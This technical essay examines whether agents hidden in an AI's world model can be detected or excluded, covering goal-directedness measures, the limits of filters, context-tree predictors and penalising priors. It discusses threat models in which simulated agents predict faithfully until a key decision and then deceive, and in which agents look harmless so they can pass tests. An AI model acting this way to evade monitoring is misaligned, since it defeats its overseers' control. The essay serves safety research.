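The two hypotheses also give every other series the same probability, because both predict that the next reading will be $20 + (x - 20)/2$ plus the draughts. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same number each hour, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. Deleting the thermostat hypothesis and giving its weight to the cellar hypothesis would not change any forecast.

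So "non-agentic" can't be a property of the distribution, and a test has to use something else. One option is to compare the systems' descriptions. The thermostat's program contains a target and a search for the best $y$, while the cellar's contains only a rate of cooling. Another is to intervene, for example by wiring the heating unit backwards. After that, a reading of 24 leads on average to 26 and then to 29, whereas the cellar has no unit to rewire. A third is to use a prior that favours one kind of explanation before any data arrive.

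### Goal-seekers against reflexes

Most of the formal tests go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked which strategy best predicts a thing's behavior. With the physical stance, you predict from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. With the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance is useful for predicting it.

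Orseau and colleagues discuss some of his examples. Newton's laws explain a falling stone more simply than a desire to reach the ground, which would leave its parabolic path unexplained. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. It is still simpler to say that it wants to win at Go, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

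They turn this into a calculation. The system under test receives inputs $x$ and produces outputs $y$. One mixture, $M_d$, contains devices, which are direct rules from inputs to outputs. Another, $M_g$, contains agents, each described by a utility function, meaning a score for outcomes. An agent takes the best action for its utility function most of the time and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. If agents and devices start out equally likely, then

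$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}$$

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its own last move and the cell in front of it, which still allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic devices. An agent could have one of four goals, each corresponding to a balloon. The penalties below are the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to the path, so a lower penalty means a better prediction.

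| What the triangle did | Device penalty | Agent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changed goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

On the straight path the gap is 6.85, which makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. The clumsy path to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because the balloon is so hard to reach that a simple device would be unlikely to get there.

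The agent penalty of 30.30 for the path with the change of goals assumes a mixture in which agents may occasionally switch goals. Without that assumption the penalty was 92.14, and the path looked like a device's. The test can detect only the kinds of agent that somebody has included in $M_g$. A triangle whose goal was to visit every corner of the grid, for example, might well be classified as a device.

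The random path is the closest in the experiment to pure chance, and neither mixture predicted it well. Modeling it as a fair four-sided die would have given a penalty of 138.6. The result was a 92% probability of a device and 8% of an agent.

The test becomes less useful if the set of devices is very large. Orseau and colleagues consider using Solomonoff's prior, but that prior contains an interpreter, a program that can run any agent from a description of its goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most the length of the interpreter more than describing its goal. For world models, this means that a designer who kept only the device half of the mixture would still have all the agents, each with its weight reduced by at most a constant factor.

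A speed prior, which penalises slow programs, makes the interpreter more expensive. But the agent descriptions in this test get their planning for free, so now everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of a utility function twice. The verdict in close cases then depends on an adjustment that somebody chose by hand. (Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also point out that the only trials were in small grids.)

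### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock that blocks a pipe as an agent. If a system makes just one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects, so testing for one requires experiments.

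In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its position ($X$) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The causal graph is $D \rightarrow X \rightarrow U$. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left, so it chooses right.

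Each of the three variables also has a mechanism, the rule that determines it. For $X$ it is the slipperiness of the ice, for $U$ it is how often the cheese is on each side, and for $D$ it is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and sees whether the decision rule changes. The mouse has to know about each change, for example from many trials under the new conditions.

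| Intervention | What the mouse does | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time | Switches to left | Its rule depends on where the cheese is |
| Make the mouse slip 75% of the time | Switches to left | Its rule depends on the ice |
| Hand out cheese regardless of position, then change the ice | Keeps its rule | It cares about position only as a means to the cheese |
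| Move the mouse regardless of its choice, then change where the cheese is | Keeps its rule | It responds only when its choice has effects |

The algorithm uses these results to label $D$ a decision, $U$ a utility, and $X$ an ordinary chance variable. Its input doesn't have to specify that the system contains a mouse. If no mechanism responds to any other, as in a simple chain of physical causes, the algorithm finds no agents.

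The thermostat fails this test. If the heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards, because the training process adapts while the finished policy is frozen and generally does not. A filter for world models would therefore miss a frozen policy inside a hypothesis, even one that pursued a goal very competently, unless the filter also examined how the policy came about.

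Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent responds optimally to every intervention. An agent that wanted to hide could break this assumption by not responding. They also give examples in which another assumption fails and the algorithm makes mistakes. When a human and a robot share the same utility, the algorithm merges them into one agent. In another example, two agents each make a choice that affects only the other's utility. The first agent can benefit from a particular decision rule if the second responds to that rule, but the algorithm labels the first agent's decision as chance.

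The simulators in the universal prior are in a similar position, because their influence on the city is acausal. The procedure might still detect them by the ordinary actions they take to control their own machinery, if the graph included those actions.

The experiments are also demanding. The mouse's graph has six variables, counting the mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs. The basic procedure checks each pair with the other four variables held fixed, trying one setting of those four after another until it finds a difference. This is feasible in a simulation, where the experimenter can rerun everything. A hypothesis in the form of a program can also be rerun, but somebody has to decide which of its billions of bits represent the ice and which represent the cheese.

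### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They also criticise the procedure of Kenton and colleagues because its answer depends on how the experimenter draws the graph. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent when the mechanisms are drawn in, but finds none when the same causal structure is drawn with no mechanisms marked.

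Their measure starts from a candidate utility function. For every level of success that is possible, it finds the most random policy that achieves that level. These policies represent everything from a hopeless pursuer of the goal to a perfect one, with no further assumptions about how it behaves. The measure then asks how much better the best of them predicts the system's behaviour than a uniform guess does:

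$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\pi'$ ranges over the most random policies, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at decision $D$, and $n_D$ is the number of options there.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best $\pi'$ also goes towards it 80% of the time, and its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess between two directions gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, since the measure tests whether the result is an accident, not whether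 it is good for the mouse.

A random policy scores 0, and so does any system that can't affect the candidate utility. MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem that would help find agents with very distant goals. If some set of variables carries all of a system's influence on a later outcome, the system appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. An agent pursuing a goal for next week must therefore also appear goal-directed towards the variables that carry its influence through tomorrow. A tester who doesn't know which variables those are might include everything in tomorrow's world, but that would usually include a record of the system's own actions. Every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so the test would be useless.

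The measure was tested on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the player towards it. When the goal was a single square, the optimal policy scored 37.8 with respect to the true reward. When the goal was four squares long, it scored 18.9. The larger goal makes the task easier, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of trying.

In practice the tester may not know the goal, so the paper also uses a small neural network to search for the utility function that best explains the behaviour. On the single-square task this search reached an average of 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8. The search can miss a good explanation, so the method guarantees only a lower bound. Errors in this direction are dangerous for a filter because they make agents look less goal-directed than they are.

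MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goals. The tester may have measured the wrong variable. The score also covers only the situations the system encounters, so two nearly identical policies can score very differently if an early choice sends them to different parts of the world. To calculate the score, the tester must be able to run other policies in the same environment. Recorded data such as the temperature readings are not enough.

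In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) address a different problem, which is how to tell whether a model fails because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. They first measure the model's relevant abilities, such as how accurately it can measure toy blocks. They then compare its performance on a larger task, such as building the tallest tower, with what those abilities would allow. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, even if they are weak, and 0 means it does no better than chance. But the experimenter has to set the task, so the method can't reveal a goal that nobody thought of.

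Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure is objective. If the mouse's grid contained a black hole instead of cheese, the mouse would end up in it wherever it went, so a random walk would work as well as a plan. The mouse's path to the cheese may also fit several goals at once, such as getting any cheese, getting this piece of cheese, relieving hunger, or keeping the cheese from somebody else. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A hypothesis that contains a whole civilisation would require far more calculation.

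Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be recognised from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that a goal can't be recognised from the weights because too many different sets of weights serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim, because the tasks only involved sorting two kinds of random points. These networks also don't plan or keep a target in memory, which are the features someone searching for agents would look for.

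### What behaviour leaves open

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that you can't determine an agent's goals from its behaviour, even if you know its whole policy. They split an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

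The driver who brakes for pedestrians may want to avoid hitting people and be good at getting what she wants. She may want to hit people and always choose the action that least serves that goal. She may want nothing and brake out of fixed habit. Or she may want, at each moment, to do exactly what she does, and be perfectly good at doing it. Watching her for longer doesn't help to tell which description is right, since all four predict the same actions in every situation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a similar example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels the highway as the destination. A drone with a correct map and a preference for highways would do the same.

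Armstrong and Mindermann show that the true description is probably not the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra bits, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple. The description with no goal, in which the planner ignores the reward and outputs a fixed policy, is close to the shortest possible. A realistic account of a person's values and biases is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. They conclude that people who agree about each other's motives must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation.

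This result seems to conflict with the view of Orseau and colleagues that "it wants to win at Go" is a shorter description than a list of weights. But the shortest program for a fixed policy may itself contain a goal and a planner, which it uses to calculate what the policy does. Armstrong and Mindermann build their goal-free description by taking a planner and a reward, working out the resulting policy, and then declaring that the policy serves no goal. The computation may be the same despite the new label, so a prior that prefers short goal-free descriptions can still leave the agent running inside one of them.

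Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take the argument beyond goals. They list four conditions for agency. A system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in order to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer:

- A person feeling their way with a stick can count as one system with the stick or without it.
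- Whether an action originates inside a system depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues also say of their own method.
- A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill, so the observer needs a rule for which goals are meaningful.
- A policy adapts if any change of output counts, but it is also a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same input.

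They call a set of such choices a reference frame. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) reaches a similar position through mathematics. It considers only a system's outward behaviour, allows the same system to be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle.

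*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws a different lesson from Dennett. It argues that if treating a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, that is good evidence that the system really is an agent. Both views may be right about the thermostat, where neither stance has much advantage, and about the driver, where the intentional stance has a large advantage.

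A designer could pick one frame and keep to it without settling this, but the choice determines which agents the filter misses. Checking every possible frame wouldn't solve the problem, because the rock is also an agent in some frame.

### How many agents could a filter miss?

Suppose a filter tries to delete every hypothesis in a world model that contains agents, and that one dangerous agent is enough to do harm. If the filter misses each of $N$ dangerous hypotheses independently with probability $m$, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - (1 - m)^N$. To keep this chance below 1%, $m$ must be about $0.01/N$ or less.

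To show that a filter is this good, an engineer would have to test it on known agents. If it misses none in $n$ trials, the engineer can be 95% confident, by the statistical rule of three, that its miss rate is below about $3/n$.

| Dangerous hypotheses | Highest tolerable miss rate | Trials needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

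Counting hypotheses is a crude method, because a hypothesis matters only in proportion to its weight. If the dangerous ones trail the ordinary ones by 10 bits, they have less than 0.1% of the total weight even without a filter. If they lead by 30 bits, they outweigh the ordinary ones by about a billion to one, and a filter would have to remove all but about one part in a hundred billion of their weight to reduce their share to 1%. A filter's acceptable error rate therefore depends on how many bits the simulators save, which nobody has settled.

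The independence assumption is also optimistic, because a fixed test that misses one frozen policy will probably miss others like it. The universal prior also includes every program that happens to pass the test, and a capable agent may have reasons to look harmless. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as present systems become more capable, their good behaviour is weaker evidence of their aims, because a system with other aims may behave well to achieve them. Simulators who match every frame of the footage until the morning of the decision would be an extreme case.

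A stricter threshold misses fewer agents but discards more harmless hypotheses. In the grid experiment of Orseau and colleagues, a filter that deleted everything with more than a 1% probability of being an agent would keep the triangle that ran in circles and the one that followed the walls, but delete the one that moved at random, which had a probability of 8%. If another hypothesis with the same forecasts survives, a false alarm like this adds only the difference in their lengths to the predictor's loss. If none survives, the predictor may never learn to forecast the process.

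A test can instead look for something that every agent must have. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is a poor guide, since circumstances may prevent an agent from acting as it otherwise could, and proposes a condition on how a system processes information. If the condition is necessary, a designer who keeps only the hypotheses that fail it will never keep an agent by mistake. The only errors will be false alarms, where the filter discards a hypothesis that contains no agent, but the model loses the predictive power of everything discarded.

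## World models limited to simple random processes

The most direct way to keep agents out of a world model is to allow only hypotheses too small to contain one. A designer could permit Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next observation depend only on the current one, or tables that look back over a fixed number of past observations. Such a table can copy the behaviour of an agent with a short memory, because a policy is also a rule from past observations to probabilities. But the table only looks up a row, without searching, planning or simulating anything.

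Fixed tables also block the attack that Christiano and Xu describe, in which simulators copy the data faithfully until an important decision and then change it. A table that uses only the last 32 bits gives the same forecast whenever those bits are the same. It can't predict well for years and then change its forecast for an important decision, unless something in the last 32 bits distinguishes that moment from earlier ones.

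### A context tree on the lamp-post data

Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, mixes all the tables up to a given depth. In the lamp-post example, it quickly learns the pattern of two minutes with a car and one without, which none of the three hypotheses captured.

Suppose the trees may look back at most two bits, and the camera has recorded 110110. The method sets the first two bits aside as a starting context, which leaves four bits to learn from: 0, 1, 1 and 0. There are five possible trees, depending on which earlier bits they look at. Each tree keeps a separate count for each context. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in some context, its forecast that the next bit there is 1 is

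$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

The estimated probability that the next bit is 1 starts at 1/2 and rises to 3/4 after a single 1. A tree whose shape takes n bits to describe has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

| What the tree looks at | Prior weight | Probability of 0, 1, 1, 0 | New weight | Forecast that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 3/128 | 3/11 | 1/2 |
| The last bit | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/11 | 3/4 |
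| The last bit, and the one before if the last was 1 | 1/8 | 3/32 | 3/11 | 3/4 |
| The last bit, and the one before if the last was 0 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/11 | 3/4 |
| The last two bits | 1/8 | 3/32 | 3/11 | 3/4 |

The weighted average of the forecasts is 15/22, or about 68%. After twenty repetitions of the pattern it is 97.5%.

There are 677 trees of depth four or less and 458,330 of depth five or less, so listing them soon becomes impossible. The method avoids this by working upwards from the deepest contexts. At each node it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back:

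$$P_w = \tfrac{1}{2} P_{\text{count}} + \tfrac{1}{2} P_{w0} \times P_{w1}$$

$P_{\text{count}}$ is the probability of the bits seen in that context, computed from the node's own count, and $P_{w0}$ and $P_{w1}$ are the weighted probabilities for the two longer contexts. The weighted probability at the top equals the sum over all the trees. The computation for each new bit grows in proportion to the depth.

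### Two games against an opponent

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, used context trees to build a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. Their program has one context tree for each bit of the next observation and reward, and the context includes the program's past actions. To choose an action, it samples possible futures from the trees and searches for the action with the highest average reward. Although the program plans, its hypotheses are only tables of counts and don't include a concept of an agent.

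They tested it on mazes and other small problems, and also on games with an opponent. In biased rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who has just won with rock always throws rock again, and otherwise throws at random. The program gains a point for a win, loses a point for a loss, and gets nothing for a tie. Kuhn poker uses a deck with only a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in a chip and receives a card. The opponent passes or bets, and then the program replies. The opponent follows a Nash strategy, so the program can earn at most 1/18 per round on average.

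| | Biased rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of experience | 10,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Simulated futures per move | 5,000 | 250 |
| Bits of history in the context | 32 | 42 |
| Average reward per round | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Highest possible average | 0.25 | 0.056 |

The program therefore played both games about as well as anyone could (the 0.06 is a rounded figure). Its score in rock-paper-scissors requires planning beyond the current round. While the opponent throws at random, every throw has an expected reward of zero, so a player who considers only the current round has no reason to prefer one. But scissors loses to rock, and an opponent who has won with rock will throw rock again, which the player can beat with paper. The best strategy is to keep throwing scissors until it loses to rock, then throw paper once and start again. The opponent throws rock one time in three,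 so this cycle takes four rounds on average and gains an average of one point, or 0.25 per round. A player who threw paper after losing to rock but otherwise threw at random would average only 0.10.

So the program must have lost on purpose nearly every time it could, to set up the opponent's mistake. When Veness and colleagues kept the trees but replaced the search with a simpler planner, the score fell to 0.20. One reason to leave agents out of a world model is to prevent manipulation. This opponent was very easy to manipulate, but the result shows that a system can steer somebody's behaviour without representing them as an agent.

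The trees learned frequencies in the opponents' play, such as how often rock follows a win with rock or how often a queen wins after a bet, but not the reasons for them. If the opponent started to lose two points for every failed throw of rock, a model of what the opponent wants might predict a change of strategy, but the trees would need new data first.

Their memory is also short. A round of rock-paper-scissors takes up six bits (two each for the program's move, the opponent's move and the reward), so a 32-bit memory covers about five rounds. An opponent who threw rock whenever the program had thrown rock ten rounds earlier would seem only to favor rock. Veness and colleagues prove their guarantees for environments that have a limited memory and follow fixed probabilities, as both opponents did. They acknowledge that the program would do poorly wherever shallow trees predict badly, and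 that it could not realistically handle real images or sound.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, left out the model of the opponent's moves. Their program also uses context trees, but only to predict the total reward that will follow each of its own possible moves, over the next four rounds in rock-paper-scissors and the next two in poker. In eight runs of each game with limited computing time, it did better than the earlier program, which needs orders of magnitude more computation to reach its best play. A system can therefore learn which of its own moves bring more reward without predicting its opponent's moves.

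### Simple predictors fail on simple data

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, a paper from 2006, gives a limit that applies to every computable predictor, including context trees. Legg counts a sequence of bits as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it. Take any predictor that a computer can run, and write a second program that does the following:

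1. Ask the predictor for its forecast of the next bit.
2. Output the opposite bit.
3. Add that bit to the record and start again.

The predictor is wrong every time, although the second program is only slightly longer than the predictor. Making the forecasts random doesn't help much, because the second program can estimate the probability the predictor assigns to each bit and output the less likely one. The predictor then does no better than guessing.

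Now suppose we want a predictor $p$ that can learn every sequence whose description length is at most $n$ bits. Legg proves that its own description length must satisfy

$$K(p) > n - c$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$ or $p$. If $p$ were any shorter, the sequence that defeats it would be one of those it is supposed to learn.

Legg also describes a predictor that is only about $2\log_2 n$ bits longer than this minimum. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits and follows those that agree with the data. If $n$ is large enough for some of these programs to contain reasoners, the predictor will run the reasoners too.

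The theorem doesn't prove that a good predictor needs agents inside it. A predictor can be complex because it contains a long list of facts about tides. A simple predictor can also learn some very complex sequences, such as a million random bits repeated forever; the theorem shows only that it can't learn all of them. The sequences in Legg's proof are also peculiar in that each depends on what the predictor forecasts. An opponent's move may well depend on what the opponent expects you to do, but the weather isn't affected by the forecast.

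### When each player is missing from the other's hypotheses

Suppose two people meet in a corridor every morning. Each can pass on the window side or the wall side, and they collide if both choose the same one. Each assumes that the other has a fixed habit, like a coin with an unknown bias, and avoids the side the other seems to prefer. If both slightly expect the other to take the window side at first, both take the wall side and collide. The next morning both expect the wall side, so both take the window side and collide again. This repeats forever, and each comes to regard the other as a fair coin, even though the other alternates sides every morning.

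A longer memory would let them notice the alternation, but it wouldn't stop the collisions. If both use the same context trees and always avoid the side they think the other is more likely to take, they will make the same choice every morning. Each will expect the other on the opposite side, so both forecasts will be wrong, as in Legg's proof. Neither person's real strategy is among the other's hypotheses, because each hypothesis depends only on a fixed number of recent mornings, while the real strategy depends on counts that go back to the first morning.

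In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players of an infinitely repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives some positive probability to the others' real strategies. They called this condition a grain of truth, and the two people lack it. If the players also respond optimally to their beliefs, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

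Finding a set of strategies for which this works is difficult, because the best response to the set has to be in the set too. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. If each player believes that the other will cooperate until a certain round, or until betrayed, and then defect forever, the best response is another strategy of the same kind, so the players have a grain of truth. If the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the set. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it predicts.

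For a long time it seemed that no large set could work. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, discuss two of the reasons. The first is a theorem by John Nachbar about repeated games such as matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Nachbar proved that no set of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

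- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The set still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that always picks moves to which the first gives at least some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly optimal response in the set.

The second is a result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, who added a tiny random amount to each player's rewards. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. The random amounts make the chance of that zero, so the players never randomise. If they could predict each other, one of them would exploit the other's fixed moves. So they don't learn to predict each other or reach an equilibrium.

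An AI whose world model allows only simple random processes is in the same position as the people in the corridor whenever it deals with something that learns. How much this matters depends on the task, since a system that trades shares deals with learners all the time, while one that forecasts tides may never do so.

### Putting the reasoners back

Leike and colleagues solved the problem by making the set of hypotheses much larger. They use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that any program can query to check whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The given program may itself query the oracle. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

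The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. Any definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program is equally likely to output 1 or 0, so either answer is acceptable. Randomness could also help the people in the corridor. If each expects the other to take either side with probability 1/2, neither side is better, so both can choose at random, which makes their expectations correct.

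The new set contains every program that can consult the oracle. It includes all computable strategies and also the best responses to beliefs about them, so every player has a grain of truth. But Leike and colleagues show that this isn't always enough for players to learn to respond well if they don't know what game they are in. In their example, two players of matching pennies each start out believing that departing from a certain habit will probably lead to zero reward forever. One repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads. The second player loses two rounds in three but never tries tails. Players avoid this problem if they use Thompson sampling, in which they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act on it for a while. The probability that each player is responding almost optimally then approaches one.

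Wyeth and colleagues extend the solution to the case that Kalai and Lehrer studied, in which the players know the game and simply maximise expected reward. They also explain why the earlier impossibility results don't apply. The new set fails Nachbar's third condition because it contains randomising strategies that no deterministic strategy in the set can follow. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because arbitrary real numbers can't be added to the rewards, and because the oracle can make two options exactly equal. As with the universal prior, a computer can only approximate the oracle, with no way to tell how close the approximation is.

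This solution doesn't help a designer who wants to exclude hypotheses about agents. The players predict each other because their hypotheses include programs that reason about other reasoners, and those hypotheses also include the programs whose inhabitants run simulations.

Meulemans and colleagues also include the predictor itself in the world model, so their agents, unlike AIXI, predict their own actions along with everything else. Suppose two copies of the same AI play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A player that treats its choice as separate from the world will defect, because defecting gives it a better result whatever the copy does. If the player instead predicts itself, it can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so it cooperates.

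The agents don't have to be exact copies. A universe that contains two similar agents has a shorter description than one that contains two unrelated agents, because part of the description covers both. A prior that favours short programs therefore favours such universes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, their agents converge to policies that are each nearly the best response to the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

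An agent using a context tree could also learn that its copy cooperates whenever it does, but only by recording the results of many rounds. With a hypothesis about similar agents, it can predict this before the first round. The copies' cooperation and the simulators' influence are both acausal, so a designer who excludes hypotheses about agents to block the simulators may also lose some useful cooperation.

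### What the smallest sufficient model keeps

Most current predictors are neural networks, and nobody writes out their hypotheses in advance. In 2024 Adam Karvonen trained a language model to predict the next character in records of real chess games, with only the moves as input. He found that a linear classifier could still read an estimate of the players' skill from the network's internal activity. When he strengthened the pattern that corresponded to high skill, the model won up to 2.6 times as often, so the network was using the estimate and not just storing it. Strong and weak players make different moves in the same position, so estimating a player's skill helps a model predict the next move.

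A designer could try to remove such information by shrinking the model. The designer can treat two states of a world model as one if they lead to the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever actions the AI takes. Merging all such states leaves only the distinctions that could matter to an AI with those sensors and actions. This is useful for testing an AI in a simulation, because the AI cannot tell the smaller simulation from the full one, however clever it is.

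For biased rock-paper-scissors, the result has only two states. In one, the opponent has just won with rock and will throw it again. In the other, the opponent will throw at random. The result omits the opponent's appearance, motives and way of choosing, but it keeps the habit that the program exploited. Merging the two states would remove the habit but make the forecasts worse.

The same applies to a chess player's skill, as long as it affects the moves. The model needs more states if the opponent learns, because it has to distinguish any two histories that would lead the opponent to play differently later. If the opponent can respond to anything since the game began, the model may need infinitely many states.

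## Priors weighted against hypotheses that contain agents

A designer who wants the predictive power of the universal prior can keep every program in it and change only the weights. If hypotheses that contain agents are longer or slower than competing hypotheses, a prior that penalises length or running time more heavily will reduce their influence, so the designer doesn't need a test that recognises agents.

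### A higher price for each bit

The universal prior halves a program's weight for every bit of length. Low-temperature Solomonoff induction divides the weight by a larger number per bit. It gives a program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary prior, a temperature of 1/3 divides the weight by 8 for every bit, and a temperature of 1/10 divides it by 1,024.

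Such a predictor might serve as a guardrail that estimates the risks of other AI systems' plans. Suppose every hypothesis that contains an agent consists of a faithful world model plus a goal, and the goal adds only one bit. If the versions with and without the goal have predicted the data equally well, their relative posterior probabilities depend only on the prior.

| Factor per bit | Share of the version with a goal | Evidence needed to make up for 100 extra bits |
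|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 100 bits |
| 8 | 11% | 300 bits |
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 1,000 bits |

The last column shows how this affects learning. Suppose one hypothesis about the lamp-post camera leaves out the rush hour, and the true one is 100 bits longer because it includes the rush hour. If the true hypothesis gains an average of a tenth of a bit per minute on the other, it catches up after about 17 hours at a factor of 2, two days at a factor of 8, and a week at a factor of 1,024.

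A steeper penalty on program length also changes forecasts that have nothing to do with agents. Under the universal prior, an outcome can be likely because one short program predicts it or because many longer ones do. Suppose one 10-bit program predicts that a plan is safe, and eight 13-bit programs predict that it will do harm. The ordinary prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit. Eight times $2^{-13}$ is $2^{-10}$, so harm has a probability of 50%. If each extra bit divides the weight by 8 instead, the same evidence gives harm a probability of 1.5%. With a factor of 1,024, the probability is about one in 134 million.

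The number of programs that make the same prediction can depend on notation alone. For example, physicists can write the laws of electromagnetism in many coordinate systems. The universal prior adds together the weights of all these versions, while a prior at very low temperature gives almost all its weight to the shortest. If the prior doesn't penalize computation, a single program can make up for this by running every version, counting how often each output appears, and printing one of the most common. If a tenth of the versions agree, their output is among the ten most common, so specifying it takes at most four more bits. But this works only if the versions agree exactly, and it needs an enormous amount of computation.

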